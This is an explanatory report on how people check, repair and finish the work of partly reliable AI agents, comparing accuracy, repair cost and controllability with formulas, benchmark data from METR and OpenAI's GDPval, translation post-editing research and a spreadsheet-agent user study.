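# Finishing the work of partly reliable AI agents: controllability, the cost of oversight and the value of partial automation

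## What it means for a person to finish an agent's work

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that uses tools such as a browser, a spreadsheet or a code editor to carry out a task of several steps. Agents often get part of a task right and part wrong, so their users end up checking, correcting and completing the work. Researchers in human–computer interaction encountered this arrangement before language models existed, in air traffic control, demining vehicles and spell checkers, and most of the vocabulary for it comes from them.

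Suppose an analyst takes 60 minutes to build a monthly sales report in a spreadsheet. The job has four steps of about 15 minutes each: copy the figures from three regional files, clean them, compute totals and growth rates, then draw a chart and write a short summary. She hands the job to an agent and a few minutes later has a workbook that looks finished. The figures are all there, the formulas are sound and the chart type is right. But two regions had recorded the same batch of orders, and the agent left the duplicates in. The totals are too high, and the error carries through to the chart and summary.

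Accuracy is the share of tasks that an agent gets right without help, and by that measure the agent scored zero out of one. If we count steps instead, and judge each one given its input, it scored three out of four. Both scores are correct, but neither measures how long the analyst will need to finish the work. If the cells hold live formulas, she deletes the duplicate rows, the totals and chart update automatically, and she retypes a sentence or two. If the agent pasted in bare numbers, she has to rebuild most of the sheet. The two cases differ in controllability (how easily, and to what extent, a person can change what the agent has produced or is doing), which is separate from accuracy.

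The work she did to correct and finish the workbook is human completion. In partial automation, the machine does some of the task and a person does the rest. If she had forwarded the same workbook unopened, that would have been full automation, in which the machine's result is used with no human work on it. The distinction depends only on what she does with the workbook. Even a read-through that finds no errors counts as human work, because it takes her time.

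### Four ways to divide the work

In the example, the agent drafts the whole report and the analyst repairs it. This is appealing because she changes only what is wrong. But she has to find the errors first, and nothing in a tidy workbook marks the bad rows.

She could instead split the job by steps. She knows which regions share customers, so she cleans the data herself and leaves the copying, the arithmetic and the chart to the agent. Hornbæk, Kristensson and Oulasvirta (2025) call this partitioning in *Automation*, a chapter of their textbook on human–computer interaction. Their example is semi-automatic parking, in which the car steers and controls its speed while the driver keeps some of the braking. They distinguish partitioning from amplifying a person's effort, as power steering does, and from lightening the overall load, as an automatic gearbox does. Splitting by steps works only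 if the analyst can tell beforehand which step the agent will get wrong. It also adds handovers, in which each party has to leave the work in a form the other can use.

Or the agent stops for approval. After cleaning the data it shows her the rows it means to keep, and waits. Such a stop, at which a person can confirm or correct the work so far, is a checkpoint. Catching the duplicates there costs one correction, before the error has reached the totals, the chart and the summary. The price is that somebody has to be around when the agent stops. (A person can also break in unprompted, to take over, redirect or correct the agent while it is working. That is an intervention.)

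The last arrangement divides the work by case. Suppose the firm needs forty such reports a month. The machine does the thirty that cover regions with clean records, and people do the ten awkward ones. Either the machine or a person does each report entirely, so only the month's workload as a whole is partly automated. This arrangement depends on the sorting rule, because if the rule sends an awkward region to the machine by mistake, no person ever looks at that report.

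Firms can mix these, of course, for instance by sorting the reports and then having the agent draft the awkward ones for repair.

People say they prefer to keep the lead when working with AI. Lubars and Tan (2019), in *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do*, offered survey respondents four degrees of delegation: the person alone, the person leading with AI help, the AI leading and asking the person for suggestions or confirmation, and the AI alone. They collected 1,000 responses on 100 tasks, from household chores to medical diagnosis. Averaged by task, responses did not favour the AI alone for any of the 100 tasks, and they clustered around the person leading. Respondents tended to be more willing to delegate when they trusted the machine and less willing when a task needed social skills or creativity. This is thin evidence about how to organise work, because each task drew about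 ten answers across two versions of the survey, respondents agreed with one another only weakly, and in 2019 hardly anyone had used an agent that could build a workbook. Still, when an agent drafts and a person repairs, the AI is in the lead, and most of these respondents said they wanted the reverse.

### Where the ideas come from

In 1951 Paul Fitts listed what people do better and what machines do better, so that designers could assign each function to the more capable party. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, working on remotely operated undersea vehicles, replaced this either/or choice with a scale of ten levels of automation. Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens revised the scale in 2000. Hornbæk and colleagues give it as follows.

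| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help; the person makes every decision |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one action |
| 5 | Carries out the action if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a set time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if the person asks |
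| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the person |

An agent that stops for approval sits at level 5. At level 6, silence counts as consent, so an analyst who is away from her desk approves the data by default. From level 7 upwards, she can only learn afterwards what happened.

The 2000 version also applied the levels separately to four kinds of function: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. A system can therefore rank high on one function and low on another. The sales agent might fetch figures without supervision but still need a signature before it sends anything to a client. The scale covers who decides and who acts, but it has no entry for repair, where a person takes a machine's finished result and changes, say, a quarter of it.

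That gap was more central to a 1997 debate between the human–computer interaction researchers Ben Shneiderman and Pattie Maes. Maes argued for software agents that learn a user's habits, act without prompting and keep working across sessions, because computing was becoming too complex for people to control every operation themselves. Shneiderman defended direct manipulation, in which people act on visible objects in the interface themselves. He argued that this lets users predict what will happen, explore and feel in charge, and he worried that agents would blur the line between human and machine responsibility and erode users' skills. According to Hornbæk and colleagues, both agreed by the end that users should be able to manipulate the agents directly.

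In 1999, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft turned that common ground into design principles for mixed-initiative interfaces, in which either the user or the system can take the next step. Several concern when a system should act on an uncertain guess about what the user wants, given the consequences of a wrong guess. Under another, designers should assume that users will often want to refine or complete what an agent has provided, and should make that easy.

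### Why agents still leave work to finish

All of this still matters because agents have not become reliable enough to make repair rare. They have improved very fast, and how reliable they look depends heavily on the success rate required.

The usual measure of an agent's ability comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a paper by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR times skilled professionals on a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then runs AI agents on the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the predicted chance of success is 50%, and the 80% horizon is the human time at which it is 80%. Both horizons measure how hard a task is, not how long the agent runs.

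In spring 2026, METR estimated the 50% horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. On its running tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon* reports an 80% horizon of a little over three hours for the same model, while the technology writer Ramez Naam puts it at four in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Requiring an 80% success rate instead of 50% therefore shortens the horizon by a factor of at least four or five.

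The curve gives a rough idea of what lies between and beyond those two points. With t for the human time, H50 and H80 for the two horizons, and p for the chance of success:

p = 1 / (1 + (t / H50)^b), where b = ln 4 / ln(H50 / H80)

With a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3 hours, the curve gives a success rate of about 91% on a 60-minute task. It reaches 99% only for tasks of about four minutes, or about ten if the 80% horizon is four hours. These 99% figures are unreliable. METR declines to report a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) also shows that the curve has the wrong shape in that range. Its reanalysis of 228 tasks and 26 AI systems found that difficulty for the AI hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time but rises steadily elsewhere. The gap between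 the 3-hour and 16-hour horizons lies where difficulty rises steadily.

A model can succeed consistently on some tasks near its 50% horizon and fail consistently on others. METR gives the example of GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. This is encouraging for anyone dividing work between a person and an agent, because about two thirds of those tasks clearly suited one or the other, but the person would need to know in advance which were which.

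METR's tasks are also self-contained and clearly specified, and they can be scored automatically. METR says that most paid work is messier, and that agents' performance falls substantially when people judge the whole result instead of running a test on it. The sales report is messy in this way because no test in the workbook checks whether two regions booked the same order.

Data from inside AI companies support this. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) described how the company's own researchers use coding agents. Over the previous six months, a person had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. The figure covers only successes, so it leaves out tasks that failed despite a person's intervention. It is also approximate, because an AI classifier judged the outcomes and OpenAI dropped sessions whose outcome was uncertain. It counts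 a single line of redirection the same as an hour of rewriting.

OpenAI's follow-up in November, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, instead measures the share of tasks that agents complete on their own. Between March and October, that share rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI cautions that some of the gain may reflect which tasks researchers chose to hand over rather than better agents, as Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports. Even if the figures are taken at face value, close to two thirds of the longer tasks were still not completed by an agent alone in October.

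Naam interprets the company data more pessimistically. By his calculation, agents reach 80% success on real work only for tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, and the OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests. He is arguing against forecasts of imminent superintelligence, and his comparison mixes different models and different ways of estimating human time. The professionals METR timed were new to each task, and he notes that a specialist might be as much as ten times faster. At that speed, a three-hour horizon becomes 18 minutes, so much of the gap between benchmark and office results may come from whose time is used to measure the task. The analyst has built this report every month for years, so the specialist's time is the relevant measure. By that measure, a 60-minute job is much longer than the tasks on which agents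 reach 80% success.

Average success rates also hide large differences between kinds of task. In OpenAI's November figures, agents working alone succeeded on 79% of tasks that consisted of monitoring a training run, 35% of those that launched one, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users. Results were similarly uneven in METR's latest evaluation. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added longer and more open-ended tasks to the suite. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models kept improving on work that a program can check but lagged on work that calls for judgment. When asked to design new evaluations, the models produced none that METR's staff considered useful.

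Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos avanzan al doble de velocidad* (2026) reports that staff at Anthropic, too, told METR that research advances mainly with AI assistance and not through fully autonomous contributions, though METR saw signs that the autonomous share would soon grow. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that work which seems complete can contain mistakes that take a person substantial effort to correct. The analyst faces this problem when she opens a tidy workbook that still contains the duplicate orders.

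## When trying the agent first saves time

The analyst can build her monthly report by hand in 60 minutes, or she can give it to the agent and deal with whatever comes back. Using the agent costs her time every month, because she has to instruct it and review the result. In months when the result isn't good enough, she also has to repair it. Her expected time is therefore

T = s + v + (1 − p) f H

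Here s is the time to instruct the agent, v the time to review its result, p the chance that she accepts the result, and H the time to do the job by hand. f is the time she needs to bring a failed result up to standard, as a fraction of H. It is 0.5 if fixing the workbook takes half as long as building it from scratch, and 1 if she throws the workbook away and starts over. It can exceed 1 if she tries to rescue the workbook before giving up. The agent's running time doesn't appear, on the assumption that she does something else in the meantime.

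Trying the agent first saves time when T is less than H, which means

s + v < H × (1 − (1 − p) f)

The formula holds only if her review finds every error. If she misses one, she accepts a bad report, and T does not include the later consequences.

Suppose instructing and reviewing together take 12 minutes. Four agents then compare as follows.

| Chance of acceptance (p) | Repair cost (f) | Expected time (T) | Compared with 60 minutes by hand |
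|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 27 minutes | saves 33 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 42 minutes | saves 18 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 42 minutes | saves 18 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 66 minutes | loses 6 |

The agent with p = 0 never produces a report she can send, yet it saves as much time on average as an agent that gets half the reports completely right and leaves nothing usable in the rest. With these numbers, she breaks even when (1 − p) f equals 0.8. Any agent whose failures leave her less than 80% of the work will save her time, however often it fails. If its failures leave nothing usable, it has to succeed more than 20% of the time to save her time.

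T is an average, so it doesn't show how much her time varies from month to month. With the agent that never finishes, every report takes her about 42 minutes. With the agent that is perfect half the time and useless otherwise, she spends 12 minutes in a good month and 72 in a bad one. On a tight deadline she might reasonably prefer the agent that never finishes.

Trying the agent first is harder to justify for short jobs. If a job takes 15 minutes by hand and still needs 12 minutes of instruction and review, even using an agent with p = 0.5 and f = 0.5 loses time, though less than a minute.

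### OpenAI's estimate for professional work

OpenAI has applied nearly the same calculation to a wide range of office work. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, had professionals from 44 occupations turn their own work into test tasks. For 220 of these tasks, other experts compared a model's deliverable with a human professional's, without labels to show which was which. The researchers then estimated the time for an expert who tries the model once, reviews the result and does the task by hand if the result falls short:

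T₁ = M + R + (1 − w) H

M is the model's running time, R is the review time, and w is the model's win rate, or how often experts rated its deliverable better than the human one. This is the analyst's formula with f fixed at 1. It includes the model's running time but not the time to write the instructions.

The tasks took experts 404 minutes by hand on average, worth $361 at median wages. Reviewing a deliverable took 109 minutes, worth $86. GPT-5, then OpenAI's best model, produced one in four to five minutes, 90 times as fast as an expert. But it won only 39% of comparisons, so an expert who tried it first would still do 61% of the tasks by hand. The expected time per task was therefore about 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or 360 minutes, making the expert 1.12 times as fast as without the model.

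The researchers also considered an expert who keeps asking for new attempts before falling back on doing the task by hand. With up to n attempts, the expected time is

Tₙ = (M + R) × (1 − (1 − w)ⁿ) / w + (1 − w)ⁿ H

As n grows, this approaches (M + R) / w. The published results for retrying match that limit, so they describe an expert who never gives up. A figure below 1 in this table means using the model loses time or money.

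| Model | Win rate | Speed, one try | Speed, retrying | Cost saving, one try | Cost saving, retrying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 0.87× | 0.46× | 0.90× | 0.53× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1.02× | 1.06× | 1.06× | 1.22× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 1.08× | 1.28× | 1.13× | 1.47× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 1.12× | 1.39× | 1.18× | 1.63× |

These savings are probably too low in one respect, because f = 1 is a harsh assumption. If experts could have repaired GPT-4o's failures in half the time it takes to do the tasks by hand, it would have made them about 1.4 times as fast instead of slowing them down. Patwardhan and colleagues did not measure repair times, but they asked further experts to rate the deliverables on which GPT-5 had lost. The most common rating was "acceptable but subpar", meaning that somebody could have used the deliverable as it stood. Only about 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic",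 and in 23% the new expert preferred GPT-5's version. The savings also depend heavily on the standard for acceptance. If the first expert had accepted everything fit for use, instead of applying the high standard of "better than an experienced professional", only about 18% of tasks would have needed redoing, and GPT-5 would have made the expert about 2.2 times as fast.

Other choices in the calculation favor the models. The published figures use averages for all tasks, but win rates fell as tasks got longer. The models therefore failed more often on the tasks that take longest to redo, so the true expected time is higher. The calculation also leaves out the time it takes to write instructions, even though the prompts contained the full context of each task. When the researchers cut the prompts to 42% of their length on average, GPT-5 did worse, so an expert can reduce s, but p gets worse.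 The review time could be too high or too low. The graders were ranking two or more deliverables, which takes longer than checking one, but they also had a professional's version to compare against, which the analyst does not. The researchers note that their calculation omits the cost of catastrophic mistakes.

The win rates are now well out of date. The Next Web (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 matched or exceeded professionals in 83% of GDPval comparisons, up from 70.9% for GPT-5.2. Those figures include ties, whereas the time analysis counted only wins. If a tie is good enough, and running and review times haven't changed, 83% gives an expected time of about 182 minutes, again about 2.2 times as fast as working by hand. Accepting "usable" rather than "better" work from GPT-5 would therefore have saved about as much time as moving to GPT-5.4. Because review takes 109 of those 182 minutes, even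 a model that never failed would make the expert only 3.6 times as fast unless review got shorter.

*Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon et al., 2026) reports actual times for the same 220 tasks. Experts who used Claude models through a chat window took about 23% less time on average than experts who worked alone (about 1.3 times as fast). These times included prompting, waiting for the model, reviewing and correcting. Different people did the tasks with and without AI, so differences between them may explain some of the gap. Quality also seems to have been higher with AI. According to an AI judge, another model, GLM 5.2, matched or beat the AI-assisted deliverables only about half as often as it matched or beat the unassisted ones.

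These results cover 44 occupations and tasks that came with complete instructions. In *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, Wan and Hatgis-Kessell (2026) report that GDPval covers 5% of occupations in the US, and they use simulations to estimate time savings for all US occupations. They estimate that current models would make at least half of the tasks much faster in 47% of occupations. Yet they found little use of Claude for 79% of the tasks with large predicted savings. They interpret this as usage lagging behind potential, but it could also mean that instructing models and reviewing their work take longer in a real office than in a simulation.

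### When to retry instead of repairing

Patwardhan and colleagues' expert either retries or starts from scratch. The analyst can also repair what she has, so after a bad result she has to choose. Repairing it costs f H. Another attempt costs her c minutes of instruction and review. With probability p she gets a report she can accept, and otherwise she faces a repair after all. Retrying is the better bet when

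c < p f H

This test is stricter than the one for using the agent in the first place, unless f = 1, when the two are the same. In that case failed attempts are worthless, so if a first attempt was worth making, a second is too, as long as the odds of success stay the same. That explains why retrying in OpenAI's results increased the savings from o4-mini, o3 and GPT-5 but also increased the loss from GPT-4o.

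With c = 12, H = 60 and p = 0.5, retrying is faster on average when f is above 0.4. At f = 0.5, retrying until she gets a good report takes an average of 24 minutes, compared with 27 for trying once and repairing the report if it fails. At f = 0.25, the repair approach takes an average of 19.5 minutes, so she should repair a failed report rather than retry.

But an agent that has failed once on a task is more likely than usual to fail on it again, because the task may be one that it can't do. Zeinali and colleagues ran GLM 5.2 repeatedly on the GDPval tasks, and it matched or beat the unassisted expert on 58% of them at the first attempt. The verdicts on the first and second runs agreed on 77.7% of tasks, compared with the roughly 51% expected if the outcomes were independent. Assuming both runs succeeded equally often, the second succeeded only about 27% of the time when the first had failed.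 If the analyst's chance of success also drops to 27% after a failure, retrying beats repairing only when f is above 0.74, so the first workbook has to be nearly worthless.

Returns also diminish in dollar terms. The average value of GLM 5.2's output per task rose from $74.19 with one attempt to $85.75 with two and $93.42 with four. Even these gains depend on somebody always recognising a successful attempt, and the figures exclude the time this takes.

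Zeinali and colleagues' runs were independent, however, so GLM 5.2 got no feedback between them. A person who has just seen two regions report the same orders can say so in the next prompt. Patwardhan and colleagues make this point about their own formula, which they think penalises the models too heavily, since an expert would adjust the prompt after a failure and would review faster with practice. Retrying can also be cheaper in review time. To reject a workbook, the analyst needs to find only one fatal error, whereas to repair it she has to find them all. (People may of course prefer repairing to retrying, or the reverse, whatever the arithmetic says.)

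### How long repairs take

Few researchers have tried to measure f for AI agents. The most direct attempt is METR's *Research Update* (2025). METR gave 18 tasks from two large open-source software projects to an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The projects' developers had taken 1.3 hours per task on average. The agent's code passed the developers' tests 38% of the time. METR reviewed 15 of the agent's submissions by hand, and none could be merged into the project without substantial further work.

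METR estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to make a submission mergeable, which puts f at about 0.54. The average was 26 minutes, a third of the time by hand, for the four submissions that had passed the tests. For the other eleven, it works out to about 48 minutes, or 0.61 of the time by hand. So this agent was close to the one in the analyst's table that never finishes but leaves half the work done. It would have saved time if instructing it and reviewing its code took less than 36 minutes per task.

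METR calls its estimates very rough. Its staff made them by comparing the agent's code with the finished human version, without involving the projects' developers. There is also reason to doubt the savings, because METR took the tasks from its own randomised trial, in which experienced developers worked more slowly when they used AI. This suggests that instructing the AI and reviewing its work, or repairing that work, took longer than people expect. The trial doesn't refute the estimates, though, because the developers could use AI without handing over a whole task.

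The problems were mostly mundane. All four submissions that passed the tests lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and three had formatting or similar problems. Each problem might be quick to fix, but all 15 submissions had at least three of the five kinds of problem METR looked for.

Translators have far more experience with this sort of work, which they call post-editing. A person corrects a machine's translation, and the field measures the effort mainly by how much the text changes and how long the person takes.

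The standard measure of change is the Translation Edit Rate, which Matthew Snover and colleagues introduced in 2006. It is the smallest number of insertions, deletions, substitutions and moves needed to turn one text into another, divided by the number of words in the target text. In the "human-targeted" version, the target is the post-editor's corrected text. If an editor makes three changes and the corrected sentence has 20 words, the rate is 15%.

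A program can compute an edit rate instantly, but the rate is an unreliable measure of effort because it leaves out time spent reading, looking up terms, and deciding that a sentence is fine as it is. In the sales report, correcting one wrong digit could take 20 minutes of checking and count as a single edit. The rate can also overstate effort, since moving a long paragraph takes seconds but can count as hundreds of edits if the measure doesn't recognise moves. *Edit Distances and Their Applications to Downstream Tasks* (2024) notes that people who use such measures often assume they reflect the work editors do, and that this belief affects what translators get paid. *Assessing Human Editing Effort on LLM-Generated Texts via Compression-Based Edit Distance* (2024) proposes a measure that gives less weight to reused passages, and tests it against the logged editing times of professional translators.

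Editing time is a better measure, but it varies a lot. In *Post-editing Productivity with Neural Machine Translation* (2019), translators worked on banking and finance texts using a database of earlier translations, with or without machine output to correct. From German into French, machine output raised their speed from about 585 to 934 words an hour, which cut the time per word by 37%. From German into Italian, speed rose only from 453 to 495 words an hour, which cut the time per word by 8%. *QE4PE* (2025) found such large differences in editing times that its researchers measured each professional's speed first and used it to assign them to groups. An f measured on one analyst may therefore be a poor guide to her colleague's.

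A firm also can't work out f from the machine's quality score, so somebody has to time the repairs. *DivEMT* (2022) compared post-editing in several languages and found that editing effort correlated poorly with automatic scores for translation quality. For instance, Vietnamese had high scores and Dutch had low ones, but more of the Dutch sentences needed no changes.

### What pass-or-fail scores leave out

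Most agent benchmarks report p, the share of tasks passed, but not f. Treating such a score as a measure of usefulness assumes that f is 1. The two agents that each take 42 minutes of the analyst's time would score 50% and 0%. Zeinali and colleagues explicitly make this assumption in their dollar values. To be conservative about partial credit, they count a losing deliverable as worth nothing even if somebody could have used part of it.

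Automatic tests can reject valid code or pass code that a project would not accept. OpenAI has warned that the tests in coding benchmarks can be too strict, because programmers wrote them to check one particular change and not every valid solution. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR's follow-up to its 2025 study, found that tests being too lenient was a much larger problem. Four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, reviewed 296 submissions by AI agents for tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems with automatic tests. They would have rejected about half of the submissions that passed the tests, even after METR allowed for inconsistency in their decisions. In a small check for the opposite error, the tests had wrongly rejected valid code on only one of 27 problems.

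To gauge that inconsistency, METR mixed in 47 human-written submissions that the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers, who didn't know which submissions these were, accepted only 68% of them, yet rated them 90% of the way to mergeable on average. *Neural Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editing Performance* (2021) found that post-editors also changed a human reference translation, though they made fewer changes to it than to machine output. Some of what reviewers change is a matter of taste, and a pass-or-fail verdict doesn't distinguish a quibble over style from a program that doesn't run.

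Much of the agents' rejected code was not nearly finished, which weakens the case for partial work. When METR counted any submission that was at least 80% of the way to mergeable, the agents still scored only about half of what they had scored on the automatic tests. Progress is also a poor substitute for f, since the last 20% of a job can take more than 20% of the time. METR asked the maintainers how long each review took and how long they would need to write the code from scratch, but not how long a repair would take.

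The share of submissions that the maintainers accepted hardly rose between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus, but the reasons for rejection show improvement. Many of the newer model's failures were only in code quality, such as ignoring a project's conventions, whereas the older model's code had failed the tests. A maintainer would probably have had less to fix, so f seems to have fallen even though p barely changed.

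Averaging partial marks doesn't recover f either. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reports a mean score of 87.3% for the model on spreadsheet tasks of the kind a junior investment banking analyst might do. That mean could come from getting 87% of the workbooks perfect and the rest entirely wrong, or from getting every workbook 87% right. In the second case, the time an analyst needs to finish the work depends on what is in the other 13%, which might be chart labels or duplicate orders that feed into every total.

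## Controllability and how it differs from accuracy

*Automation Accuracy Is Good, but High Controllability May Be Better* (Roy, Zhang and Vogel, 2019) defines controllability as how easily, and to what extent, a person can modify an automated result by hand. If an agent pastes a chart into an analyst's spreadsheet as a picture, she can easily crop it but can't correct any of the bars. If it fills the sheet with numbers instead of formulas, she can change anything, but not easily.

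Their definition covers finished results. It makes sense to extend it to work in progress, because an agent may work for minutes or hours, and a person who redirects the agent early may have nothing to repair later.

Consistency is different from both accuracy and controllability. An agent that leaves the duplicates in the workbook every month is inaccurate but consistent, and the analyst soon learns where to look. Another agent might fail just as often and leave workbooks that are just as easy to edit, but make a new kind of mistake each time, so she would spend longer looking for it.

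Autonomy is how much an agent does between points where a person is involved. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) stress that it depends not only on the model but also on how someone has set up the agent. The same model can work through the whole sales report unattended or stop after every step. Either way, it can leave live formulas or bare numbers in the report.

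Users don't separate these properties very well, because their impression of an agent's accuracy depends partly on what they can do about its mistakes. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) describes an earlier experiment with a tool that recommends citations. People who could adjust the tool's settings judged the same recommendations more relevant. But when users can only point out a system's errors, they may underrate its accuracy and trust it less.

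### Why a less accurate agent can save more time

The formula for the analyst's expected time, T = s + v + (1 − p) f H, has separate terms for accuracy (p) and repair effort (f). Suppose she can choose between two agents for her 60-minute report, and instructing either one and reviewing its work takes 12 minutes.

Agent A gets 80% of reports right, but it works directly in the regional files. When it fails, she spends 30 minutes restoring the files and then 60 minutes building the report by hand, so f is 1.5. Agent B gets 60% right, but it leaves live formulas and changes nothing else. Its failures take her 18 minutes to fix, so f is 0.3.

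| Agent | Accuracy (p) | Repair cost (f) | Time in a good month | Time in a bad month | Expected time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 1.5 | 12 minutes | 102 minutes | 30 minutes |
| B | 0.6 | 0.3 | 12 minutes | 30 minutes | 19.2 minutes |

Agent B fails twice as often as Agent A but still saves her almost 11 minutes more per report. A would need an accuracy of 92% to save her as much time as B does. B would match A's 30 minutes only if it got every report wrong.

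Making A's failures easier to undo may be easier than making it more accurate. If A worked on copies of the files, she could delete a failed attempt and start over, so f would fall to 1 and her expected time to 24 minutes. To save the same six minutes through accuracy, A would have to improve from 80% to about 87%. If two agents take equally long to instruct and review, the one with the lower (1 − p) f is better, so halving the repair time saves as much time as halving the failure rate.

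The numbers for B are optimistic. METR roughly estimated f at about a third for AI-written code that had already passed its tests, and higher for other AI-written code. Controls can also take time to use. If B made her approve so many steps that instruction and review took 11 minutes longer, A would be the better choice. Controllability also matters less as agents improve. If both agents were right 99% of the time, B's advantage would shrink to about 43 seconds per report. The more accurate agent can also be the better choice if she misses some errors.

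### When people prefer the slower way

In an online experiment with 750 participants, Roy, Zhang and Vogel tested how accuracy and controllability interact. *Automation* describes the task as a game in which people operated a simulated crane and had to choose between using the automation again and continuing by hand. Real users face this choice whenever an automated result is wrong. The researchers argue that the choice depends on how accurate people think the automation is and on how controllable the task is.

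When controllability was high, participants' satisfaction stayed constant even when the automation was very inaccurate. This is compatible with the arithmetic for agent B, whose mistakes are frequent but quick to fix. However, satisfaction can differ greatly from time saved. The other main finding was that participants overall strongly preferred manual control to automation, although manual control was much slower.

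They preferred it even when controllability was very poor. Good manual controls can't be the whole explanation, because then the preference should have faded as the controls got worse. Some participants may have enjoyed driving a crane, which would not apply to deleting duplicate rows. Others may have disliked waiting for a machine that might fail. Whatever the reason, asking people which arrangement they liked would have been a bad way to find the fastest one.

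Robotics researchers have found similar gaps. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (2017) compared ways of steering a robot arm to spear bites of food. Participants tended to prefer steering the arm directly to letting it act on its own, although direct steering was worse on every objective measure. They also blamed the system for failures that happened while they were steering. In *Beyond Task Performance* (2025), people and a robot made the fewest errors at the highest level of automation, but people rated the experience better at a moderate level.

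Not every study finds this. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (2015) found only a non-significant trend towards preferring the slower of two methods. This surprised its authors, because earlier studies had linked satisfaction closely to speed, even when users gave up control. In earlier studies where users preferred more control, the methods took about the same time. One participant disliked the faster method at first but came to prefer it slightly with practice. Preferences formed in a single session, as in most of these experiments, may not last.

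People also want control for reasons beyond better results. In *Controllable Complementarity* (2025), 116 participants worked with AI partners in a shared workspace. They rated partners whose behaviour they could set as more predictable, effective and enjoyable than partners with hidden settings, even after the researchers adjusted for scores. A firm might reasonably give its staff some of the control they want, but it should know how much time this adds.

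### What makes an agent's work easy to change

Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, built an agent for work much like the analyst's. They began with a prototype in Microsoft Excel that paused after each step and let users correct that step without restarting the task. Eight people used it to plan orders for a food warehouse. All eight found the corrections useful, but being able to make them does little good if users are afraid to, and five hesitated because they couldn't predict what else would change. Participants also complained that they couldn't undo a step.

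The finished agent, called PISTA, runs mostly on Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash model. It has most of the features one would want in a controllable agent:

- **Visible steps.** PISTA first lists the steps it plans to take and the decisions the user may want to make, such as how to treat missing values. At each step, it then shows the formula it used, the cells the formula reads and the cells it fills.
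- **Pauses.** It stops when it changes data or formulas, or makes a choice that affects later steps. It bundles smaller operations together, because people testing the prototype found very fine steps tedious.
- **Local edits.** The user can type a correction that applies only to the current step and leaves the rest of the spreadsheet intact.
- **Undo.** If a correction affects later steps, PISTA redoes those steps as a new branch and keeps the old one. The user can compare the two versions or go back.

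How an agent displays a change also matters. If one formula fills 500 cells, PISTA shows the formula once instead of highlighting all 500. The analyst would then read a single rule for combining the regional files and have a fair chance of noticing that it allows the same order to appear twice. If she looked through the rows instead, she could scroll for a long time without noticing the duplicates.

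Sabouri and colleagues then tested PISTA with 16 people aged 21 to 31. Twelve were graduate students, and the other four worked in financial analytics. Each participant did one task with PISTA and another with a version of the agent that lacked its special features, in varied order. This version changed the spreadsheet directly and summarised what it had done. The researchers adapted both tasks from questions on Excel forums. One involved pricing orders with a lookup formula, and the other included removing duplicates that differed only in capitalisation. An expert had confirmed that each task could be done within 15 minutes.

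Each task had five requirements, and the researchers measured success as the share that participants met. They also counted the problems found and the prompts participants sent, and collected ratings. Finally, they asked participants to explain what the agent had done and why, and scored the explanations by counting relevant points, such as a mention of a specific formula or mistake.

| Average per participant or prompt | PISTA | Plain agent | Statistical test |
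|---|---|---|---|
| Share of requirements met | 0.53 | 0.50 | None reported |
| Problems detected | 2.12 | 1.75 | None reported |
| Words per prompt | 12.9 | 27.6 | p < 0.001 |
| Relevant points in explanations | 4.38 | 2.94 | p = 0.015 |

Participants also sent fewer prompts with PISTA than with the plain agent, where the average was 4.00. The paper gives PISTA's average as 3.18 in one place and 2.19 in another. They rated PISTA as more helpful and felt more in control, and 12 of the 16 felt more ownership of the result. Fifteen used the branches, typically three times in a session.

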